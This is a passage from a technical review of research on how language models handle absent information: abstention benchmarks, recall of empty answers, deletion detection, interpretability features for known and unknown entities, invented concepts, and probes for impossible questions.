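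The improvement in the last column depends heavily on the text's wording. Among pairs that contrast a complete source with a partial one, models given the better prompt got about 95% to 100% of pairs right when the text included "this is the complete list" or a paraphrase. They got only 6% to 15% right when they had to infer completeness from the type of source. In those pairs, they got at least 91% of the complete sources right but no more than 22% of the partial ones, because they usually answered "no" to both. The models may therefore often be recognizing statements of completeness when they appear to be reasoning about it.

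Other prompts mostly reduced one error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure, from 26.9% to 13.0%, but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. The researchers also built questions from real conference proceedings. Qwen answered "unknown" to all of them when it was given the rule but no room to reason, even where a full index justified "no". With the same prompt, Gemma answered "no" to almost all.

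Some models in ClosureBench were too cautious, while the models here were too quick to say "no" when given a plain prompt. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast proves little by itself. But Qwen and Gemma reacted in opposite ways to the same prompt, so models probably don't share a general bias towards "no" or "unknown" that one correction could remove.

### When the right answer is an empty set

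Both of these benchmarks put the records in the prompt, whereas the LM-KBC task tests what a model recalls from training. AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically, hosts the latest edition. A system receives a subject and a property and must list every correct object without searching the web. If the property is bordering countries, the correct answer for the Dominican Republic is {Haiti}, and for Mauritius, an island, it is the empty set, which is a clear case of "no value".

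If *S* is the set of predicted objects, *G* the correct set and *T* the number of matches, the score for a row is:

- 1 if *S* and *G* are both empty
- 0 if only one of them is empty
- 2*T* / (|*S*| + |*G*|) otherwise

Answering "Haiti and Cuba" for the Dominican Republic scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. For Mauritius, an empty answer scores 1 and any guess scores 0. Nearly 20% of the test rows have an empty answer, so a system that never abstains can't score much above 0.8. The organisers' baseline never abstains and scores 0.2964, so most of its losses come from wrong or incomplete answers on the other rows.

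*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry that scored 0.6836. It uses the base version of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The system gives the model a few completed examples, some ending in "none", and samples 64 to 256 continuations. It keeps the answers that recur often enough and returns the empty set if none do. For example, it names a city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agree on it.

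Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that a value exists. The model sometimes repeatedly named the same city of death for someone still alive, and about 40% of the people in this part of the task are alive. Khalil and Mourad therefore added a first step in which the model completes "As of 1 July 2026, [name] is" with "alive" or "dead". If the model answers "alive" in all 16 samples, the system returns the empty set. Otherwise, it moves on to the city of death.

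Across all six properties, the final system left 89.2% of the truly empty rows blank (recall). Of the rows it left blank, 72.2% were truly empty (precision), so more than a quarter of its abstentions were on questions that had an answer. The life-or-death check raised the F1 score for abstention from 0.773 to 0.798, and the score for cities of death by 0.03. The gain is modest because the examples ending in "none" and the recurrence threshold already caught most of the empty rows.

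The two-step check is useful because whether a value exists can be easier to recall than the value itself. Khalil and Mourad point out that text mentions whether someone is alive far more often than where someone died. The check also has only two possible answers, and a model may infer the right one from a person's birth date or when they were active. A model that cannot recall where a person died can therefore still give good evidence about whether a place of death exists.

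The check also separates two reasons for an empty answer. If the person is alive, there is no city of death, so the answer is "no value". If the person is dead but no city recurs, the city is an unknown value. A system can earn a perfect score on the task without distinguishing the two, because AKBC defines the correct answer as empty "if the person is still living or no city is known".

### Six scenarios for abstention

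*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six scenarios. These scenarios only partly match the kinds of absence in database theory.

| Scenario | Definition | Closest kind of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Known unknown |
| False premise | The question rests on a false statement | No value, inapplicable property or nonexistent entity |
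| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Unknown value |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a personal viewpoint | None |
| Underspecified context | The supplied text lacks a key detail | Information missing from the input |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | Information missing from the input |

"False premise" covers three cases that call for different replies, and no scenario covers ordinary obscure facts such as a parish clerk's birthplace. Kirichenko and colleagues also count any reply that avoids a direct answer as abstention, whether it says "I don't know", gives a caveat, or explains what is wrong with the question. So "I don't know" counts as a good answer to a question about Alan Turing's spouse, although he had none. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

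How well models abstained varied greatly with the reason for abstaining. They did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows, with nearly perfect recall on one such dataset. On a set of medical questions, recall was close to zero. Larger models did hardly any better, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. When a question left out necessary details, models often made them up and then calculated an answer. One such question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

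In two comparisons, reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, abstained an average of 24% less than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics, where their answers to solvable problems had improved. Their chains of thought often included doubts about a question that were missing from the final answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but the weakness also appears in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models, most of them newer, with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Reasoning training again widened the gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained, and the reasoning models wrote at length about questions they should have declined to answer. The largest model had 32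 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

### Noticing what someone removed

To recognize that a question lacks a detail, a model must notice that something is missing. AbsenceBench (Fu et al.) tests a simple form of this by giving models both a document and a copy with lines removed, so they can compare the two. An ordinary program could find the missing lines instantly. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on proposed changes to computer code.

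The difficulty is specific to deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, three models found the insertions with F1 scores around 99.5%. This fits their explanation that a deletion leaves attention no position to operate on, whereas an inserted line provides one.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't amount to a fixed limit. The deleted line still has a position in the original, so a model can look for the matching line in the copy and detect that it is missing. Later scores suggest that models can do this. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on machine-readable descriptions of benchmarks, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code it scored only 23 or 45, depending on the prompt, because it listed many lines that were still there. It found at least 92% of the deleted lines, but it named 13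 or 26 lines on average when fewer than four were missing.

A coding agent wrote the programs for this rerun, and their design affected the results. In the first attempt, the two prompts scored 71 and 59 across all three kinds of document combined. The scores rose to 96 and 92 after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, added checks and reran failed batches. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the testing procedure rather than the newer model.

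In practice there is often no original to compare with. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, reports a companion paper's tests of two ways of finding facts missing from a note. Both list the facts in the consultation transcript, then check each against the note. The first caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones. The second caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. An automatic optimiser produced the second method's prompt and, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, arrived at the listing method without anyone suggesting it.

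With a list of what should be there, a model can check for each item instead of searching for what is missing. This works only if the model can tell what belongs on the list. In a database, the schema specifies this. The placeholders that helped in AbsenceBench are no use here, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

### A missing distinction or an unused one

Suppose a model answers "unknown" about Service F although the prompt declares the relevant facts complete. Two different failures could produce this answer. The model may not distinguish the open-world version of the prompt from the local one, so its hidden states for the two are the same in every respect that matters. Or the hidden states may differ, but the later layers fail to turn the difference into "false".

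Some results hint that models can make distinctions they don't use in their answers. A better prompt raised Qwen's share of correct pairs from 42.8% to 68.1% with no change to its weights, and reasoning models often expressed doubts that their final answers did not reflect. But a prompt that asks for reasoning also gives the model more text and computation to work with, so it may create a distinction that was not there before.

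Khalil and Mourad's entry raises the same problem for facts. When asked repeatedly for the areas of 100 places, the base model gave the right figure at least once for 95 of them, and the instruction-tuned version for only 69. The tuned model may still hold some of the missing facts but no longer produce them, although Khalil and Mourad write that it "forgot facts it learned". Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model can get a pair right by reacting to the words "complete list" without assessing what the list covers. Settling these questions requires comparing the hidden states for prompts that differ only in why the information is missing.

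## Can a model tell a known entity from an unfamiliar or invented one?

Hidden states are easiest to compare between questions that differ only in a name, such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" Training data contains a great deal about LeBron James, while Wilson Brown is invented. Models' hidden states differ sharply between such questions, often by the last token of the name. It is less clear whether the difference represents that Wilson Brown does not exist or only that the name is unfamiliar. If it represents only unfamiliarity, a real player few people have written about would produce the same signal.

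### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues began by sorting names by how much a model could recall about them. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, complete facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. These labels are approximate, because a model can guess a city's country correctly, or get the few tested facts wrong but still be able to recall others.

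They then applied a sparse autoencoder to the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. To favor features that track knowledge in general, they computed this score separately for each of the four entity types and ranked features by their lowest score. For example, a feature that scores 0.5 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

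The features that best separated known from unknown entities appeared in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model (2 billion parameters), the top "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature was active on Wilson Brown and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

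Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features simply track how predictable the text is, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess from its beginning. On ordinary web pages, the smaller Gemma model showed almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the predicted probability of the token (0.067 for the "known" feature and zero for the "unknown" one). They also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The "unknown" feature was active more often in all three models, as expected, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of those songs may share a title with something older.

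The names used to select these features all came from Wikidata, so the unknown players and songs were nearly all real. The "unknown" feature was selected for separating real things the model could recall facts about from real things it could not. Its activity on Wilson Brown shows that an invented name activates the same feature as an obscure real one, but gives no reason to think the feature means "does not exist".

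### What the features do

Steering showed that these features affect whether the model answers. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, regardless of entity type. Adding the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in Llama adding the "known" feature did not reduce refusals.

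The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before Google trained it to chat or decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably repurposed an existing signal.

In one of their examples, the unsteered model said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no facts about, was born in Berlin. When a moderate amount of the "unknown" feature was added, the model said that it had no access to such personal details. With more, it said that it couldn't find any information about a player of that name, and at still higher settings it asked for the correct spelling or called him a soccer player. In all its refusals, the model expressed ignorance without denying that Barnhorst exists.

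The feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. When a model recalls something about a person, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads, at the end of the prompt, attend to that token and copy out what the model has stored about the person. In the smaller Gemma model, two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20, retrieve words like "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

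These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature at a name reduced their attention to that name, even for famous names, and adding the "known" feature increased their attention to unknown names. The researchers compared each effect with that of ten random features. The top "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of them in the smaller Gemma model and all ten in Llama. In the larger Gemma model it outperformed only one, though the second-best "unknown" feature outperformed nine. The mechanism is therefore well supported in two of the three models and less certain in the third.

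Weakened retrieval alone can lead a model to guess as easily as to refuse, since the words "player" and "born" still make some plausible city a likely answer.

The signal has less influence on a model's answers about its own knowledge. The smaller Gemma model was biased towards "yes" on questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", even for unknown names. Steering moved the answers only slightly in the expected direction.

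Ferrando and colleagues found a different kind of feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, by looking at the end of the question instead of at the name. This feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The ordinary texts that activated it most included one about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" and one about a patient whose condition the hospital had not disclosed. In database terms these are unknown values, since the fire had a cause and the patient had a condition. This feature is the closest thing in the study to an explicit marker for one kind of missing information, though it predicts errors only moderately well.

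### Declining by default

Researchers have traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When this model simply continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes that he plays pickleball. Asked the same thing in a chat, it apologises and says that it can find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The circuit behind the apology works roughly as follows:

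1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. Any personal name also tends to activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball".

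For Michael Batkin, nothing happens at the third step, so the default does not change. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features anyway, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "hypothetical" instead of "basketball".

Other interventions fitted the account less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required changes much larger than any natural activity in the features. The steps above are probably only part of the mechanism.

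The same circuit explains a common type of hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known" features, more weakly than Jordan's did but enough to switch off the default. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly, the model eventually declined for Karpathy too.

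The circuit treated recognizing Karpathy as if it were the same as having information about his papers. In a database, a row for Karpathy would establish that he is on record, but one would still have to look in the cell for his papers. The circuit therefore gives no protection against a question about Alan Turing's spouse, because Turing is famous but never married.

The circuit also fits neither of the two ways a model might represent absence. In Haiku the "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and clearly affect the output, so they are an explicit marker, whereas if absence were silence, no feature would be active in place of the missing facts. But the marker is on by default and marks a failure of recognition, so the model does not need to detect that anything is missing. The marker works like a database column whose default entry is "unknown", which the system overwrites whenever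 it finds a record.

Gemma's "unknown" feature is active on only about 0.5% of tokens in web text, which is consistent with two explanations. The feature could detect unfamiliar names, or it could come on by default for every name and go off when the model recognises the name. It would be inactive most of the time in either case, since most tokens are not part of a name. Steering can't distinguish between them, because adding a feature bypasses whatever normally turns it on.

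### Invented concepts and rare ones

Studying how models handle nonexistent entities requires many names that certainly refer to nothing real. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 by recombining parts of real names. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and combined pieces of conference titles into "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a public collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers, and discarded any name with an exact match.

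The researchers asked models whether each concept existed. They also asked questions that assumed it did, such as what it meant or what its date or place was. A second model judged whether each reply abstained. Across the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 92.7% of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B on 90.9%, Mistral 7B on 66.1% and Gemma 3 12B on 26.7%. The next table shows the percentage of replies that failed to abstain on a smaller set of invented events, works and places.

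| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

The most striking case is GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When asked whether an invented entity existed, it almost never answered yes, but it answered four in five questions about where such entities were or took place. It may have a signal that it uses for the first kind of question but not the second. Or the first question may itself prompt doubt, since people seldom ask whether something "actually exists" unless it might not.

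Some replies that abstained still contained falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 replies contained something false or invented. Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Among the Qwen 3 models, abstention mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters and worsened at 32 billion, and Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version on almost every type of question. All of these models are at least a generation old, and the researchers note that commercial chatbots that search the web first often do better, probably because the search finds nothing.

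To compare invented concepts with real ones, the study added common concepts, with at least 500 matches in Dolma, and rare ones, with at most 15. It compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of concepts. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in common, 57% and 10% respectively.

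Jung and Gonen reasonably take this as evidence that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests, but it is weaker evidence that models can't tell the two apart. Suppose a model abstains on 90%, 80% and 70% of invented concepts for three types of question, and on 60%, 50% and 40% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, even though the model abstains on invented concepts 30 percentage points more often. Differences in how much models tend to abstain in general would also raise the correlation.

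The verification method also limits what the benchmark can show about existence. Zero matches in a huge collection of text is good evidence that a phrase names nothing, though the collection stops in 2023 and some concepts may be newer or missing from it. But invented concepts have no mentions and rare ones have up to 15, so any difference in a model's behaviour could come from whether the concept exists or from how much the model was exposed to it.

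When models abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but declined the particular question, for instance by saying that the concept had no associated date. Such replies fall under "no value" or an inapplicable property. Most models gave a similar mix of replies for rare and invented concepts, including admissions of uncertainty, suggestions of a typing error and requests for context.

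### Obscure people and invented people

Separating the effect of an entity's existence from the effect of a model's exposure to it requires comparing obscure real entities with invented ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) includes this comparison for four models from Bielik, a family of open Polish language models, with sizes from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Every question had the form "Who is …? Answer in one sentence", or "What is …?" for cities. Brzezinka measured each model at the last token of the question, before it had generated any text.

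Besides an ordinary linear probe, Brzezinka used two measures that need no labelled examples to fit a classifier, based on how concentrated a layer's activity is. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the activity is *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ², and one of the measures, the inverse participation ratio, is

IPR = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

With four neurons, activations of (2, 0, 0, 0) give an IPR of 1, and activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is one in the first case and four in the second. The idea was that recalling a stored fact would concentrate activity in a few neurons, while making something up would spread it across many. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares.

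For athletes, the AUROC ranges across the four models were as follows. The middle column uses whichever concentration measure did better.

| Comparison | Concentration | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous or obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real or invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

Each score comes from the best of many layers, so chance alone would produce more than 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented athletes and picked the best layer again, the cutoff for the top 5% of shuffled scores was about 0.70 to 0.72 for the concentration measures and 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are far above these cutoffs, but the lowest score in the third row, 0.70 for the smallest model, can't be distinguished from chance by this test.

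The second row is the more important of the two strong results. All its names belong to real people, so neither nonexistence nor the oddity of invented names can explain the clear difference in the model's states. Brzezinka concludes that a filter built on the signal "reads familiarity, not existence", and could be used to send a question to a search engine but not to tell a user that somebody is fictitious.

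The probe's scores of 0.82 to 0.91 in the third row need explaining, because they should be near chance if the probe detects only familiarity. Some of the obscure athletes may have appeared in the training data a few times. Invented names can also differ from real ones in ways a probe can detect, such as unusual combinations of syllables. In the larger models, token count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.64. None of these clues requires the model to represent that a person does not exist.

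Models that recognized a famous athlete could still make false statements about him. When all five sampled answers had to be correct, the four models, from smallest to largest, got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes right. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, since an answer cut off by the length limit could count as wrong. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model's activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model routinely attributed invented championships to famous people.

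The models almost never declined to answer. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, an automated audit found two refusals and one hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same instruction, consistently declined for 7 of the famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. Bielik's failure to abstain therefore probably comes from how its developers trained it to answer. Gemma's refusals show no sign of a special response to nonexistence, since it declined slightly more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones.

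Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, followed this up with a steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Moving its hidden states towards "unfamiliar" at a single layer raised the refusal rate for famous names from 24% to 100%, and moving them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for unfamiliar names from 73% to zero. Even without steering, the famous athletes Gemma declined to describe tended to have the lowest familiarity scores among the famous ones.

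### Retreating to a safer claim

An honest response to an unfamiliar name can be a more general answer instead of a refusal. Someone who knows only that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can say that he was probably born in Australia without naming a town. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but say only what they have grounds for. When these aims conflict, a speaker can retreat from a specific claim to a more general one that is still true.

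The study used Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia learned only from the Pile, a public collection of text, so one can look up how often a name occurred in its training data. The researchers replaced real people, companies and products with invented ones that sounded similar, then counted how often a sample of the names occurred in the Pile. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name occurred at most twice.

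A probe at the last token of the name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models larger than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle of the network, roughly where the Gemma features appeared. A second probe, just before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to write something specific, such as "Victoria", or general, such as "a region in his country". This probe performed better in the larger of the two models tested. In both models, it was near chance in the early layers and improved with depth.

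The Pythia models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, for invented names as well as real ones, so their answers did not combine the two signals. An unlucky first word might commit a model to a specific answer, so Srinivas and colleagues also measured the surprisal of complete answers that they supplied. Surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the answer, so a likely answer has low surprisal. Correct general answers had lower surprisal than wrong specific ones in the smallest models, but the larger models preferred the wrong specific ones. Longer descriptions of the person strengthened this preference.

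Pythia wasn't trained to answer people, so this result is roughly what one would expect. In encyclopedias and news reports, "was born in" is usually followed by the name of a place and seldom by a phrase like "a region in his country", so a model that predicts such text well will usually produce a name too. The experiment shows that a signal of unfamiliarity doesn't by itself make a model's claims more cautious. It doesn't test whether chat training can connect the two.

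Giving a more general answer is also honest only if the person exists. "He was born somewhere in Australia" may be a good answer about an obscure cyclist, but if no such person exists, it is as false as a more specific answer. A model would need to distinguish unfamiliar people from nonexistent ones to use general answers safely.

### Exposure or existence

If familiarity reflects exposure in training, it should increase gradually with the amount of text about an entity. Brzezinka's follow-up study tested this on 240 invented Polish people and cities and 1,200 real ones, whose Polish Wikipedia pages ranged from the most visited to the least. In the largest Bielik model, the rank correlation between a probe's familiarity score and page views was 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The share of correct answers also rose with page views, from 6% in the least visited tenth to 68%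 in the most visited.

The most direct evidence for exposure comes from PLLuM, a set of models that Polish researchers made by further training existing models on Polish text. This training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1. Each pair shares an architecture, so the additional training is the likely cause.

The scores for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 also separated real names from invented ones, but hardly varied with popularity, with correlations no higher than 0.11. A little-known Polish writer scored about as high as a national celebrity, and both scored above an invented name. This result is consistent with a signal for existence but doesn't establish one. The models' training data probably contained little text about most of the people on the list, including those famous in Poland, and page views are a poor guide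 to how often each name appeared in it. The probe was also trained only on popular and invented names, so it could have relied on any feature that set the invented names apart. Comparing only obscure and invented names, as was done for Bielik, with names matched closely for form, would show how much of the separation remains.

Training text also limits what any model could learn about nonexistence. If the text never mentions a village, only the sound of the name can help a model tell whether the village is real. A model can learn that something does not exist in two ways. The text may include a statement that it doesn't exist, as with Sherlock Holmes, or with Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to orbit inside Mercury. Or the text may cover a subject almost completely, so that a missing item probably does not exist, just as a missing entry means "no" in a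 complete database. A model trained on thousands of pages about the Beatles has grounds for concluding that they never recorded "Turquoise Submarine", but far weaker grounds for concluding that there was never a basketball player called Wilson Brown.

An experiment that separates the two accounts needs things that are familiar but do not exist.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Exists** | Warsaw | A hamlet with almost no written record |
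| **Does not exist** | Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city where SpongeBob SquarePants lives | A newly invented town |

The known signal should be strong in the left-hand column and weak in the right-hand one if it tracks exposure, or strong in the top row and weak in the bottom one if it tracks existence. A researcher could find a direction that separates Warsaw from the hamlet, both of which exist, and test whether it also separates Bikini Bottom from the invented town, neither of which does. If it did, that would mean the direction represents familiarity.

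Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of nonexistent things in the bottom row of this table. They placed 100 statements about either well-known fictional things or newly invented ones before a true statement, and asked 21 open models whether the true statement was true, false or neither. Statements about invented things generally made models abandon more of the truths they had previously accepted than statements about fictional things did, often more than half. The researchers report that differences in spelling and wording can't fully explain the gap. So nonexistent things can affect a model quite differently depending on how familiar they are. The experiment does not test whether the model also represents that neither kind exists.

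To find a direction for nonexistence, a researcher would look for one that separates Warsaw from Bikini Bottom, with familiarity held equal. It might represent only "this comes from a cartoon", so the researcher should also test it on another kind of nonexistent thing, such as the hypothesized planet Vulcan compared with Neptune. Steering would provide a further check. Adding a direction for nonexistence while the model processes a question about a famous real person should make it answer that there is no such person, whereas the directions found so far make it answer that it doesn't know.

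Unfamiliar names can also test whether a signal tracks unfamiliarity or nonexistence, if some of them would have to appear on a list that the model has good reason to treat as complete, such as the list of US states. An invented state and an invented Polish hamlet may both be absent from the training text. A signal for unfamiliarity should be about equally strong for both, while a signal for nonexistence should be stronger for the state.

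## Does a model represent that a question has no possible answer?

To recognize that the question "What is the capital city of Albert Einstein?" has no answer, a model has to represent how the parts of the question fit together. A signal for unfamiliar names would not help, because Einstein and capital cities both appear throughout the training data of any large language model. Researchers have mostly studied such representations using impossible arithmetic, broken computer code and nonsensical events, where the error is easier to pinpoint.

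### False presuppositions and category mistakes

In 1905, when France was a republic, the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence "The present King of France is bald". He read it as claiming that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald, which makes it false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence presupposes that there is a king rather than claiming it. Strawson argued that because there is no king, the question of whether the king is bald doesn't arise, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

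A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it usually remains when the sentence is negated. "Turing's wife was a chemist" and "Turing's wife was not a chemist" both assume that Turing had a wife. Linguists call the words and constructions that introduce such assumptions presupposition triggers. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) points out that these triggers make communication efficient, but risky when the assumption is false.

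"The capital city of Albert Einstein" is a category mistake, because it applies a property to the wrong kind of thing. It can be treated as a special false presupposition (that Einstein is a country or region), and Codd's I-mark did not distinguish it from the spouse of an unmarried person such as Alan Turing. The best replies still differ, because "he never married" is a fact about Turing, while "people don't have capital cities" is a fact about people in general.

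Models accept false claims more readily when a question takes them for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested this at five levels of presupposition. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B handled false claims accurately 72.7% of the time at the lowest level and 15.5% at the highest. With medium reasoning, the figures were 78.8% and 29.6%. Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, was tested with reasoning on and fell from 80.0% at the lowest level to 55.2% at the highest. The high scores at the lowest level suggest that these models often had the knowledge to reject a false claim but failed to use it when the wording assumed the claim was true.

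Models can also get presuppositions right for the wrong reason. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), the older models RoBERTa and DeBERTa perfectly matched human judgments of what the original test sentences presupposed. The researchers then replaced words so that the supposed presupposition no longer followed from the trigger. Model predictions reflected this change in only 24% to 52% of cases, apparently because the models relied more on sentence structure than on meaning. A probe that separates sound questions from unsound ones could likewise be detecting their form.

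### A direction for impossible problems

Formal rules determine whether a problem in mathematics or programming has an answer. Du and Hu used a language model to generate 800 pairs of mathematical prompts and 800 pairs of prompts about Python. The two prompts in each pair involve the same kind of operation, but only one has an answer. The impossible ones include 84 ÷ 0, the square root of −9 in the real numbers, and the Python expression `'hello' + 5`, which raises an error because Python can't add a number to a piece of text. Du and Hu left out questions that are merely hard or whose answers nobody knows. They matched the lengths of the prompts so closely that length alone distinguished possible from impossible prompts no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

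They wanted a direction that separates the two groups, but hidden states also vary with topic, phrasing and format. They therefore found the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most and removed them from every hidden state. If the columns of *V* are those directions, then, leaving aside a centring step, what remains of a hidden state *h* is

*r* = *h* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*h*)

The impossibility direction is the difference between the group means of these remainders, scaled to length one:

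*d* = (mean *r* for impossible − mean *r* for answerable) / ‖mean *r* for impossible − mean *r* for answerable‖

A new prompt's score is cos(*r*, *d*). Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and answerable prompts vary only in the first, which tracks topic. The method removes that number. If the remaining two average (2, 0) for answerable prompts and (2, 2) for impossible ones, then *d* = (0, 1). A typical answerable prompt scores 0, and a typical impossible one scores 2/√8, or about 0.71.

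Du and Hu tested 11 open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on both subjects. Across these 22 combinations, the direction separated new impossible prompts from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.939 and a minimum of 0.841. These scores use only the hidden state before the model generates anything. Removing the shared variation helped less than the method's complexity might suggest, since the same calculation on the full hidden states gave 0.907. A more flexible linear classifier did about as well without the removal.

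The direction also captures more than difficulty. It separated impossible problems from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but hard answerable problems from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

In a smaller comparison, a probe on a model's hidden states identified impossible prompts better than the variation among its answers did. Du and Hu sampled ten answers from a Llama model for each of 100 mathematical prompts and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation identified the impossible prompts with an AUROC of 0.625, while the probe reached 0.841. Variation may miss some of these prompts because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as in the LM-KBC task.

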